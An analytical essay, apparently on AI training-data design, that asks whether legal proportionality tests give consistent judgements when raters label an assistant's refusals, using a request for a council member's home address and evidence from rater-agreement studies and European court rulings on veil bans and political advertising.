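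Raters can do the same with refusals. If the council member has received death threats and the user wants the home address to complain about a missed bin collection, most people would readily withhold it. Most would readily give the address, though, if it were an official residence whose front steps had been the usual place for protests for years.

Urbina replies that these lopsided cases rest on intuition. A strong feeling that warnings are worth the trouble does not explain how anyone could measure trade against health, and he sees no reason to give up his objection without such an explanation. Jud Mathews (2021), reviewing Urbina's book, finds its case against proportionality unconvincing overall but useful for showing where the two sides really differ. Mathews co-wrote a defence of proportionality with Alec Stone Sweet, so he is not a neutral reviewer.

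The philosopher Ruth Chang comes closer to an explanation. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart when the previous one was easy to compare. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The death threats and the official residence could be the ends of a similar series. The argument's weak point is that reasoning by small steps can fail with vague words. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Endicott could say that comparability also fades gradually, with no particular step at which it ends.

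Möller objects that Webber's view, read literally, would make nearly every policy a mere choice, since nearly every policy does better on some criteria and worse on others. No legislature could then ever get a policy wrong. Möller does not claim to have shown that unrankable options never occur. He says that anyone who relies on them must explain when they occur, and that having several criteria is not enough to make options unrankable.

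Another way to compare values without a common unit is to compare the proportion of each that has been satisfied, as Chapman (2013) argues in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*. Suppose B gives the user 70% of what would help the protest and keeps 95% of the council member's privacy, while C gives 100% and keeps 10%. Chapman proposes equal proportional satisfaction as the goal, and B comes much closer to it. Raters would still have to agree on the percentages and on why 70% of a protest should matter as much as 70% of someone's privacy. Chapman treats equality as a principle of fairness, which is reasonable, but a rater who thinks safety comes first has no obvious reason to accept it.

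### Options on a par

Even after all this, some choices seem impossible to rank. If a rater cannot say that either B or C is better, the two may still not be equally good. To test whether they are, let C+ be C with an added paragraph on the rules for lawful protest, which makes it slightly better than C. If B and C were exactly equal, C+ would also be better than B. But the rater may still be unable to choose between B and C+.

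Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. It seems to show that B is neither better than, worse than nor equal to C, and so that the two are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to resist that conclusion, one of which is to say that the comparison is vague. John Broome asks readers to hold one option fixed and line up versions of the other from worst to best. Somewhere in the middle is a zone where neither option is better. If the zone contains a single version, the two options are equal there. If it is wider, Broome thinks that within it, the claim that one option is better than the other is neither true nor false. His argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples, but one can accept that the comparison is vague without accepting the principle.

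Chang answers that "better", "worse" and "equal" leave out a fourth relation, "on a par". Two options are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are too different to be equal. She would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par. So she thinks options that the usual definition calls incomparable are often comparable after all.

A rater can toss a coin between equal options, but when options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one of them, and the commitment itself becomes a reason to choose it. One rater might decide to be someone who puts privacy first, and another might put protest first, without either making a mistake. Chang also objects to treating such cases as merely vague and settling them by decree, because a decree doesn't explain how the options compare. A developer could settle the training data by decreeing that B wins, but would still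 owe a reason to a user who asks why.

Da Silva uses parity to defend balancing, and says it arises where Alexy's formula gives a stalemate. He concludes that courts should then defer to the legislature. In a labelling scheme, raters would similarly defer to the developer's written rule. Caviedes objects that parity can also arise outside stalemates. This objection has some force, since the grades record how heavily a refusal burdens someone but not the kind of burden. Withholding one trivial fact is clearly a light interference, but a user may reasonably feel insulted if the assistant implies that they are a stalker.

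### Balancing as giving reasons

In his main reply, Möller gives up measurement. He separates interest balancing, which puts costs and benefits on a scale, from balancing as reasoning, in which a judge considers everything relevant and argues for a conclusion. He points out that even a common unit is not enough for good balancing. If the state killed one healthy person to give organs to five others, the costs and benefits could both be counted in lives, and five is more than one, but almost everyone would still call the killing disproportionate.

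Möller uses Jeremy Waldron's distinction between strong and weak incommensurability to assess the objection. Under strong incommensurability, neither value outweighs the other and they are not equal, so reasoning cannot settle which should come first. Under weak incommensurability, the values have no common measure, but argument can still show which should come first. Möller accepts that weak incommensurability is common but thinks it harmless, because judges who balance by reasoning don't need a common measure.

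Möller's example is *Hatton*, a European Court of Human Rights case about night flights at Heathrow airport. The first panel of judges decided for residents who could not sleep, but a larger panel later decided for the British government. Möller argues that a cost-benefit analysis would have made the case very easy, since the economic gains were large and the residents, a fairly small group, could move. He concludes that the judges must have been doing something other than cost-benefit analysis. This argument is somewhat hasty, because people also disagree about costs and benefits, including what a night's sleep is worth.

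Critics ask why judges need the test if balancing only means reasoning about everything relevant, since they could simply address the moral question. Möller responds by addressing that question directly in the case of Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill and wanted her husband to help her die. He lists the possible reasons for banning assisted suicide and discards those the state may not rely on. He then asks whether the risk of abuse is real, whether a safeguard such as a doctor's involvement would deal with it, and, if not, whose interest matters more. He has gone through roughly the test's four steps without using its vocabulary.

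The reply works better for the test as a whole than for its last step. Raters know what to look for when they answer the early questions. But if balancing is reasoning, raters at the last step have to think about everything relevant and decide, which they would do without a test. Alexy would say that his formula fills this gap. He insists that each number stands for a proposition, such as "the interference with the freedom of expression is serious", which someone has to defend by argument, often moral argument. Taken this way, the formula organizes the reasons without measuring anything. But it still treats serious against serious as a tie, which Tsakyrakis and Webber reject.

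Niels Petersen defends balancing on more practical grounds. In *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, he argues that Alexy's theory does not accurately describe the cases in which the German court strikes laws down, so an objection to the theory is not necessarily an objection to the court. In *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, he says the critique has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative, and he examines several, including versions of the test without balancing and categorical rules about what a right covers. A labelling project could likewise stop after the necessity step, but then B and C may both pass, leaving raters no basis for choosing between them. Or it could rely on a fixed rule, as OpenAI does for private information.

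### What each view predicts about raters

None of these views directly implies a particular kappa. Raters can agree perfectly even where there is no correct answer, just as drivers in Britain all keep to the left without thinking it is the correct side. If a training course tells raters to favour privacy whenever they are torn, they will choose B over C nearly every time, but their agreement won't be evidence against Webber's view.

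Raters can also disagree when a shared answer exists. People who guess a stone's weight by eye will give different answers, even though the weight is a fact with a standard unit. Two raters could accept a common scale for privacy and protest but disagree about how many people asking for the address are dangerous. They could also agree on every quantity but disagree about whether to add the quantities up, as in the organ case. How much raters agree on balancing is therefore only weak evidence about whether the values are incommensurable. The same caution applies to the 2016 experiment on how legal experts judge proportionality, which also comments on incommensurability.

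A developer could investigate where agreement comes from by training two groups of raters separately, with the same description of the test but different instructors and worked examples. If agreement is only convention, raters should agree within each group but the groups should diverge, especially on requests unlike any in the examples. If there is a shared answer, or at least a shared way of reasoning towards one, the two groups should reach similar answers. Similar answers would not prove this, since raters from one culture may bring the same convention with them. Divergence would be stronger evidence against a shared answer, unless one instructor had taught the test badly.

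The views also differ over a case on which raters split 50–50. A near-tie on a common scale should be fragile. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B and C then have equal scores, so if 90% of raters prefer C+ to C, 90% should also prefer C+ to B. If B and C are on a par, incomparable or vaguely related, the small improvement should barely matter, and the split might move only to 55–45. Repeating the question adds a second clue:

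| What lies behind the 50–50 split | Same rater, asked again | C+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie on a common scale | often changes | most choose C+ |
| Two camps with fixed priorities | rarely changes | still close to even |
| On a par, no commitment | often changes | still close to even |
| On a par, with commitments | rarely changes | still close to even |

Labels alone cannot distinguish the second row from the fourth. Asking raters whether someone who chose the other response made a mistake might help. Members of a camp should tend to say yes, while people who merely committed to one of two reasonable options should tend to say no. Separating parity from incomparability or vagueness looks much harder, because all three allow the same choices.

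Even the contrast with a near-tie is less clear than the table suggests. Anyone can tell that a stone with a pebble glued to it is heavier than the same stone without the pebble, but they may not know whether it is heavier than a different stone of about the same size. The small improvement fails to settle the second comparison because they don't know the stones' weights precisely enough, even though weights are fully commensurable. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for this ignorance, because it treats an obvious difference as a large one. The difference between C+ and C is obvious in this way, because C+ is C plus a paragraph.

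Giving raters better information should separate the two explanations. For refusals, a researcher could tell raters how many people who ask for such addresses go on to harass someone, and how much more attention a protest at a home attracts, and then vary the danger in steps from negligible to extreme. Raters should agree at the two ends on every view except the most literal reading of Webber. If the split in the middle comes from ignorance, the disputed zone should shrink as raters learn more. On Endicott's or Chang's account, part of it should remain however much they know. A zone that never shrinks would support those accounts, but raters with fixed and opposite priorities would also produce one, so the researcher would also need the repeated labels to tell the two apart.

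One way to test Möller's view is to compare raters who read each other's arguments with raters who see only each other's grades. If balancing is reasoning, the first group should move closer together than the second, and the better argument should persuade raters more often than the more popular one. If reasoning cannot settle the balance, arguments should bring raters no closer together than grades do, and any convergence should be toward the majority's view.

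Finnis's point about attachment could be tested too. A researcher could ask raters how strongly the reasons favour B or C before they choose, just after, and a month later. If the reasons seem balanced before the choice and decisive after it, with no new facts in between, a rater who repeats the same label months later may only be staying loyal to the earlier choice. If raters are already confident before choosing, and become less confident when a relevant fact changes, that would be better evidence that they are responding to the case.

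## How far trained people agree in experiments

The closest thing to an experiment on balancing alone comes from the law of war. An army may attack a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die, unless the deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers also call this rule proportionality, but the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* explains that the term works differently in different branches of law. In war, it covers little more than the balancing step, because most of the other questions fall under separate rules.

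### How many civilian deaths are too many

In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people apply this rule. They recruited 289 academics who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Each participant read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an invasion. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, and its loss would damage the enemy's ability to run the war. The other was a fairly small airbase, one of three. Both were near a densely populated area. The researchers told participants that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same gain, so participants did not have to judge necessity.

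Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. For the headquarters, 91% of academics, 97% of officers and 74% of the public said yes. At those rates, two randomly chosen academics would agree 84% of the time and two officers 95%, though an enemy headquarters is an easy case.

Those who said yes then chose one of four answers: that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, that it was permissible up to a number of civilian deaths they had to name, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. Because both targets had real military value, the researchers expected anyone who understood the rule to name a number.

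They judged the answers by convergence, sensitivity and robustness. Convergence meant that people in the same group gave similar numbers. Sensitivity meant that the answers changed with the value of the target, which should matter. Robustness meant that the answers did not change with details that should not matter, such as which target came first, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned a figure of 30 deaths.

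The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which the public did not. But no group converged, as the quartiles in Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, make plain:

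| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Airbase: median | Airbase: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, the academics' interquartile range was 450 deaths, or 3.6 times their median. Even their 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) gives the officers' range as 183, slightly more than the quartiles in the table imply. This is much narrower than the academics' range but still more than three times the officers' median. In both the academic group and the public, someone at the upper quartile would accept ten times as many deaths as someone at the lower one. Expertise seems to have improved people's understanding of the question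 without making them agree much more closely.

Some of the spread followed nationality. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their non-American counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. No national group met the researchers' practical standard, which was an interquartile range no larger than the median. The non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 times for the American officers. Academic field and combat experience made no real difference. A developer who hired raters from a single country might therefore get a higher kappa, but part of the gain could reflect a shared local convention.

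The evidence on robustness to irrelevant details is weaker. Statman and colleagues report that such details influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. Academics who read about the headquarters first tended to name higher numbers, but that effect was significant only at the 10% level.

### Whether asking for a number exaggerates disagreement

Raters who label refusals normally answer yes or no, so the spread in these numbers may be a poor guide to how much their labels would vary. The spread also covers only respondents who named a number, which for the headquarters meant 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public. It leaves out everyone who would accept no deaths or almost any number, and in that respect it understates the disagreement.

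In another respect, the results overstate the disagreement. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who commented on the 2019 report, thinks the spread comes partly from the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions, and partly from different estimates of the military advantage. The different estimates are a disagreement about facts. The scenario described the headquarters' strategic value as considerable but said nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war. Two officers could weigh lives in the same way and still name very different numbers because one expected the attack to end the war and the other expected it to delay the enemy by a day.

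The researchers attribute the disagreement to the weighing step. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the test lacks a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths, and that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version that stated how many lives the attack would save could.

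The quartiles also give a rough estimate of how often the academics who named a number would have agreed on a yes-or-no question. About three quarters of them would permit an attack on the headquarters that killed 50 civilians, so two picked at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63% of the time. They would agree only half the time at 125 deaths, and 63% of the time again at 500. Agreement would be almost complete at one death, which nearly all would permit, and at a million, which nearly all would forbid.

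A yes-or-no question therefore produces more matching labels, but only because the labels don't show how far apart people's limits are. People still disagree about any case that falls between those limits. Some cases clearly fall outside them, such as an example from military manuals, quoted in an article on Just Security, in which bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept that experts agree on extreme cases like this, but think that most real attacks lie in between. Nobody knows yet whether most refusals also lie in between. Until somebody finds out, a developer could raise or lower the agreement figure by changing the share of easy cases in the sample.

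Amichai Cohen, who also commented on the 2019 report, doubts that the rule was ever meant to produce a number. He says it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to take precautions, such as gathering intelligence, issuing warnings and investigating afterwards. According to Cohen, international criminal courts have convicted people under the rule only where they had failed to take precautions, never for excessive deaths alone. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It proposes understanding the rule through virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person deciding.

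Cohen's approach is easier to turn into instructions because raters can check whether an assistant looked for a safe way to help, such as giving the council member's office contact, far more easily than they can set an acceptable level of danger. But the approach mostly repeats the necessity step. It explains why B, which gives the office contact, is better than A, the flat refusal, but it doesn't help raters choose between B and C, which hands over the address.

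### Wording and legal training

Two raters may also disagree because they read differently worded accounts of the same case. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) asked administrative judges, law students and other students to carry out a proportionality analysis of legal cases that differed only in framing. The wording nudged readers either to support or to oppose the challenged legal act.

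The wording affected the students without legal training most, the law students less and the judges least. Van Aaken and Sarel's 2022 abstract describes the judges' bias as weak, and a 2025 revision calls their susceptibility minimal. The judges were susceptible to other behavioural effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality, so they were not simply more careful people.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to hire reliable raters, but it does not prove that training was the cause. People are not randomly assigned to become judges, and judges differ from students in age, experience and probably temperament. Other experiments have also found large framing effects among judges. In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, the researchers asked judges about a contract based on a mistake both sides had made. They report on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that 82% of judges favoured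 cancelling the contract in a buyer's case but only 41% did in a seller's, although the legal rule treats the two alike.

That experiment varied whether the outcome looked like a gain or a loss, and this framing may be harder to resist than slanted wording. Both can affect how raters see a refusal. A summary could say that B "withholds" or "protects" an address, and B could look like a loss of the address or a gain of the office contact. It seems safer to show raters the original request and responses, without a summary, than to rely on their training.

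### The order of cases

A case's position in the queue may affect how a rater labels it. Ori Plonsky and four colleagues studied this using 386,109 American asylum cases decided between 1980 and 2013. Judges granted 33% of the applications they heard first in the day and nearly 60% of those they heard sixth. Unlike proportionality rulings, asylum decisions concern whether a person qualifies for protection rather than whether a restriction on a right is justified, but they provide a very large record of trained people making similar decisions in sequence.

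The jump from 33% to 60% probably exaggerates the effect of order. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, each later position raised the odds of a grant by 5.4%. Starting from 33%, moving five positions later raises the grant rate to only about 39%. The rest of the jump may reflect differences between judges. For example, those who hear six cases in a day might be more generous throughout. The researchers also thought the cases probably came up in random order, but they weren't certain.

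They therefore ran three experiments in which they controlled the order of the cases. Members of the Jewish public in Israel decided whether to approve requests that restricted someone's rights, such as keeping a young suspect in custody before trial. In the first experiment, 218 people decided six cases in a row and 220 decided just one. The two groups were about equally lenient on the first case, but those with six became more lenient as they went on. The pattern held in a second experiment with 901 people who already knew the type of case, and in a third with 501 people who decided twelve cases each. The participants were lay people, but their cases set a public interest against an individual right.

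Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, in *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, think fatigue is the wrong explanation for why the order of cases affects decisions. They point out that order also affects decisions when fatigue is unlikely, and suggest that people's wish to be consistent, or at least to look it, shapes their later decisions. If they are right, rest breaks alone will not remove the effect. An earlier study of Israeli parole judges had found the opposite, with more refusals of parole later in a session, though critics have attacked it on several grounds.

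If every rater in a labelling project sees the cases in the same order, they may drift together and agree on labels that are too lenient for the late cases. Kappa would not reveal the error. Giving each rater a different random order makes individual labels noisier but stops the drift from favouring particular cases. Practice cases might also help. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* proposes that people avoid extreme ratings until they have worked out how to use the scale, so a developer could discard the first few labels of each session. That would not remove a drift that continues through twelve cases.

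### Whose protest it is

The request for the council member's address leaves out what the protest is about. Two Polish experiments suggest that this detail could matter more than wording or order. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, Kantorowicz and Weinshall (2022), in *Ideological bias in constitutional judgments*, asked participants whether to allow a demonstration and varied how close the organizers' politics were to the participant's own. In both experiments, participants were much more likely to approve a protest by a group they sympathized with.

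The first experiment, with 359 people, tested whether hiding the group's identity would reduce the bias. Half the participants rated the importance of the right to demonstrate before they learned who was protesting. The researchers hoped these participants would keep to their neutral rating, but once they knew the group, they were as biased as the other half.

The ratings made without that knowledge were about as low as the ratings people gave when they knew the protesters were their political opponents. The bias therefore seems to come more from favouring one's own side than from punishing the other. Hiding the cause of a protest altogether, which the experiment did not test, might make raters more even-handed but also lower the value they place on protest in general. More of them might then mark the refusal as justified.

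The second experiment, with 1,651 people, was more successful at reducing the bias. Before deciding, some participants read a declaration and others read and signed one. The declaration was a promise either to be impartial or to give constitutional rights their proper weight. Signing either one reduced the bias. Reading without signing also reduced it when the declaration was about rights, but apparently not when it was about impartiality. Signing a declaration takes little effort, so it is worth trying with raters, though the effect of a single promise may fade over several hundred cases.

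Reminders about rights can affect people differently in different countries. The Israel Democracy Institute also reports survey experiments in which 1,756 Israelis and 1,335 Canadians decided whether to allow a demonstration. Mentioning the constitutional right to demonstrate raised approval in both countries. In Canada, approval rose most for protests that participants disagreed with, while in Israel it rose only for groups that participants already supported, which increased the bias. The researchers attribute the difference to how widely people in each country accept constitutional rights as common ground. A developer with raters in several countries would have to test such an instruction in each of them.

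In the 2016 experiment on targeted killings, legal experts' judgements also followed their politics. Recruiting raters with varied politics would keep one side's sympathies from dominating the labels, but would probably lower agreement on political requests.

More literal instructions might help more. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* (2026) tested a related bias on 300 lay people and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for a party influenced them less when they were told to follow a rule's plain meaning than when they were told to consider its purpose or good policy. This finding favours fixed rules, such as OpenAI's ban on giving out private information. It helps less at the balancing step, which has little plain meaning to follow and asks raters to weigh the same kind of considerations that gave sympathy more influence.

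### From vignettes to labelling work

Short written scenarios leave out much of what happens in a court. A judge hears both sides, often discusses the case with colleagues, writes down reasons and may face an appeal. Because the scenarios omit these safeguards, they may make courts look less consistent than they are. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, discusses the safeguards and whether findings from students apply to judges.

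The objection has less force for raters, who usually work alone from a short text and hear no argument from either side. A vignette experiment is closer to their job in this respect than to a judge's. However, the participants decided between one and twelve cases, while a rater may decide hundreds and so has more time both to learn and to drift. The stakes also differ. Someone who has to name an acceptable number of civilian deaths may be guessing at a quantity they have never considered, and might be much more consistent about addresses and phone numbers.

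The largest gap is that Statman and colleagues showed each participant each target only once. An academic who wrote 50 might have written 200 a week later. The tenfold spread could therefore come from experts with firm but conflicting limits, experts with no firm limit, or a mixture of both.

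## How far courts agree

Court rulings sometimes come close to repeated measurements. Two bodies may rule on the same law, much as two raters might label the same refusal, or one court may rule twice on nearly the same law, like a rater who sees a refusal again months later. There is a well-known example of each, and the judges in both had far more evidence and argument to consider than participants in vignette experiments.

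### Two rulings on France's face-veil ban

In 2010 France banned clothing that conceals the face in public places. The maximum fine was 150 euros, and the law exempted clothing worn for health, work, sport or traditional festivities. About 1,900 women in France wore the full-face veil at the time, out of a population of about 65 million.

In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights voted 15 to 2 to uphold France's ban on face coverings in public. In *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2018), better known as *Yaker v. France*, the UN Human Rights Committee applied a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and found that the same ban violated religious freedom. Two of the 13 participating members dissented.

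France told both bodies that the ban protected public safety, because the police need to be able to identify people. Both accepted that a state may sometimes need people to show their faces, but they thought a blanket ban went too far, so on this justification the ban fails at necessity. The Court said that France could achieve its objective by requiring people to uncover their faces where there was an established risk or a suspicion of identity fraud. The Committee also mentioned one-off duties to uncover the face.

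France's other main argument was "living together", the idea that life in society requires people to show each other their faces. The Court accepted this as part of protecting the rights and freedoms of others, although it worried that such a flexible notion could be abused. The Committee called it "very vague and abstract" and said France had not identified any specific right of others that a veil infringed. It added that the ban would have failed even if the aim had been legitimate.

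| Justification and step | European Court | UN Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: legitimate aim | accepted | accepted in principle, but no specific threat shown |
| Safety: necessity | failed | failed |
| Living together: legitimate aim | accepted | rejected |
| Living together: necessity | no separate finding | failed |
| Living together: balancing | passed | failed |

The published opinions allow only a rough count, because neither body discussed suitability separately or voted on each justification. The two dissenting judges in Strasbourg agreed with their colleagues about safety, while the two dissenters on the Committee disagreed with theirs. So 28 of the 30 people involved apparently thought that safety could not justify the ban, but only 13 thought the same about "living together". A randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen Committee member would agree 85% of the time on safety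 and 24% of the time on "living together".

The gap probably comes largely from how France described its aims. There are many ways to protect people from attacks and fraud, so it was easy to think of one milder than a ban. But if the aim is for people to see each other's faces in public, only uncovered faces will fully achieve it, so the ban passes the strict reading of necessity almost by definition. The Strasbourg dissenters, Judges Nussberger and Jäderblom, suggested education and awareness-raising instead, but these would probably have worked only in part.

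Raters could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an assistant withholds a council member's home address. A rater who words the aim as "to keep the council member safe" can look for other ways to achieve it, but if the aim is "to keep home addresses private", only withholding the address will do. Two raters who word the aim differently may then disagree at the necessity step without noticing why, so the instructions should settle the wording first.

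### Why the two bodies reached different results

In *Banning the Full-Face Veil*, Cleveland (2021) attributes the split to differences in the treaties, the institutions and the facts. Cleveland sat on the Committee in *Yaker* and voted with the majority.

The Covenant allows limits on religious practice to protect the "fundamental" rights of others, while the European Convention omits the word "fundamental". The Court also gives national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, which is especially wide for religious matters. The Committee has no equivalent doctrine. It supervises more than 170 states, many of them undemocratic, and Cleveland points out that a government could equally use "living together" to make women cover their faces. The facts also differed. The woman in *S.A.S.* wore the veil only when she chose to and nobody had enforced the ban against her,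 whereas Sonia Yaker wore it routinely and a French court had fined her twice.

These differences matter, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Nussberger and Jäderblom had the same treaty, doctrine and facts as the other fifteen judges, and still concluded that the ban was disproportionate and probably had no legitimate aim. Of the 47 members of the Council of Europe, 45 had no such ban, which the dissenters took as a very strong sign of a European consensus. The majority saw no consensus, because some states were still debating a ban and in others the veil was so rare that the question had never come up.

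Much of the split may come from how each body handled doubt. The Committee repeatedly faulted France for not demonstrating a point, while the Court relied on the wide margin of appreciation to conclude that the ban "can be regarded as proportionate". Two raters with the same doubts would give opposite labels if one followed the Committee's approach and the other the Court's, just as they would if they used different rules for ties in Alexy's formula.

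Cleveland calls the decisions inconsistent but not contradictory, since France could comply with both by relaxing its law. A rater has no similar option and must label a refusal either justified or unjustified.

### Two rulings on political advertising

The Swiss animal-protection association VgT wanted to show a television commercial about animal rearing. The Swiss authorities refused because the law prohibited political advertising on radio and television. In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the refusal violated freedom of expression, partly because VgT had few other ways to reach the whole Swiss public, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2001).

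Twelve years later, a similar British law prevented a campaign group from advertising on television about the treatment of primates. This time seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights heard the case, *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), and upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. Five of the eight dissenters (Ziemele, Sajó and colleagues, 2013) called the two prohibitions "essentially identical".

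In both cases the Court accepted that a state may try to stop rich groups from buying political influence, but it tested the bans differently. Judge Bratza, who voted with the majority in *Animal Defenders* (2013), explained in a separate opinion that the *VgT* judges had asked whether the ban was justified against that particular association. They found that it was not, because VgT was not a powerful financial group and only wanted to join an existing debate. In *Animal Defenders*, the majority asked mainly whether the rule was justified in general. It held that the more convincing the general reasons for a rule are, the less its effect on one applicant counts, so a ban can be justified even when it catches a harmless advertiser.

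The necessity step became much weaker too. The majority said the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it should have adopted less restrictive rules. The judges did consider an alternative, letting campaign groups advertise outside election periods. They thought it reasonable to fear that wealthy interests would set up front groups and that case-by-case decisions would lead to uncertainty and accusations of bias. But those fears could be reasonable even if the alternative would have worked.

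The two panels also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that both bans covered only radio and television. In 2001 this counted against Switzerland, because a ban that left other media alone did not seem to meet a pressing need. In 2013 it counted in Britain's favour, because the ban was narrow and left the group free to use newspapers, posters and the internet. Both inferences are sensible, and raters could split the same way over response B, which withholds the council member's address but gives the dates of public meetings. One rater could see withholding only the address as restraint, and another as a sign that the danger can't be very serious.

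In 2008, the Court found a Norwegian ban disproportionate when applied to a small pensioners' party. Lewis writes that the 2013 judgment departed from the Court's recent case law, and *ECHR (Animal Defenders International v UK)* (2013) describes the majority as abandoning its earlier strict scrutiny. Different panels decided the cases, so the Court is only loosely comparable to a single rater. But the change doesn't look random, because the 2013 majority set out a different method and defended it.

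A labelling scheme can fairly easily prevent this sort of disagreement by specifying whether raters are judging one refusal or the policy behind it. Suppose the person asking for the address is obviously a harmless retired neighbour. A rater judging the single case might choose C, which hands over the address, while one judging the policy would choose B.

### What judges' votes show

The votes within each panel are another source of evidence. The table gives the share of all possible pairs of judges who voted the same way, and adds the British asset-freeze case, *Shvidler*:

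| Case | Restriction justified | Not justified | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VgT* | 0 | 7 | 100% |
| *S.A.S.* | 15 | 2 | 78% |
| *Yaker* | 2 | 11 | 72% |
| *Shvidler* | 4 | 1 | 60% |
| *Animal Defenders* | 9 | 8 | 47% |

The seventeen judges in *Animal Defenders* split nine to eight, the closest split possible on a yes-or-no question. Judges discuss a case before they vote, so the figures for the other cases probably overstate how often they would have agreed independently. Five well-known cases are also far too few to estimate how often judges dissent in general.

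In the face-veil cases, judges and Committee members agreed with their own colleagues more than 70% of the time but with members of the other body only 24% of the time. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from something the members of each body shared, such as their legal text, their doctrine of deference or their discussions. The 30 votes therefore can't be treated as independent readings of the same test.

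Politics is another possible cause of disagreement. Bartels (2009), in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*, used American free-expression cases to test whether judges' ideology affects their decisions more under some legal rules than others. In these cases, the Court applies different levels of scrutiny to different kinds of law. Under strict scrutiny, the usual level for laws aimed at the content of speech, the Court presumes the law is invalid, and the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must be substantially related to an important interest, and the Court makes no presumption either way. At the lowest level, the Court presumes the law is valid.

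Bartels compared two theories of what restrains judges. If any strong presumption does, ideology should matter little at the highest and lowest levels of scrutiny and a lot at the intermediate level. If only strong protection of rights does, ideology should matter least under strict scrutiny and most at the lowest level. Bartels used a statistical model to estimate how well each justice's liberal or conservative leanings predicted their votes at each level. Strict scrutiny significantly reduced the influence of ideology, while intermediate and low scrutiny both left it strong. This result is closer to the second theory, since the presumption at the lowest level did not seem to restrain the justices much.

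It is unclear where proportionality belongs on this scale. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, notes that the American judge Stephen Breyer has associated it with intermediate scrutiny, which would suggest lower consistency. But the Canadian version makes the government justify its measure, as strict scrutiny does, while the wide margin in *S.A.S.* looks more like the lower levels. The strictness of the version may matter more for consistency than the number of steps, though this inference is very indirect and tentative.

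Strict scrutiny might also reduce ideological voting because it nearly determines the result. A developer could get the same effect by telling raters to reject any refusal that lacks a compelling reason, but the labels would then favour disclosure.

### Whether split decisions prove the test unreliable

People seldom take a case to a country's highest court when the answer is obvious. Suppose judges would agree 98% of the time on clear cases and 55% of the time on hard ones. Suppose also that hard cases make up 5% of all restrictions but 80% of those that reach a top court. Judges would then agree on about 96% of all restrictions but only 64% of those they decide. The matched cases are even less typical, because lawyers choose them for their conflicting results and write very little about routine cases where courts agree, such as two rulings upholding a speed limit.

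Split decisions show that the test fails to settle some disputes even among experienced judges with plenty of time, and these are the disputes for which a test would be most useful. But they cannot show how often judges would disagree about ordinary restrictions. A better estimate would come from giving a second panel the files from a random sample of routine decisions, without telling it the original results.

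Deference can make two bodies disagree, as it probably did over the veil, but it can also make them seem to agree more than they do. Parliament passed the British advertising ban without a dissenting vote, and every judge who heard the case in the High Court and the House of Lords found the ban proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights attributed those judges' deference to Parliament's expertise and long consultation, and its majority in turn gave "considerable weight" to the views of both Parliament and the British judges. The later judgements agreed with the earlier ones but were not independent of them.

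The same thing would happen if a second rater could see the first rater's label and tended to defer to it. Agreement would rise even if neither rater weighed privacy against protest any better than before. Raters should therefore label each case before they see anyone else's answer, including the developer's.

### What courts have that raters lack

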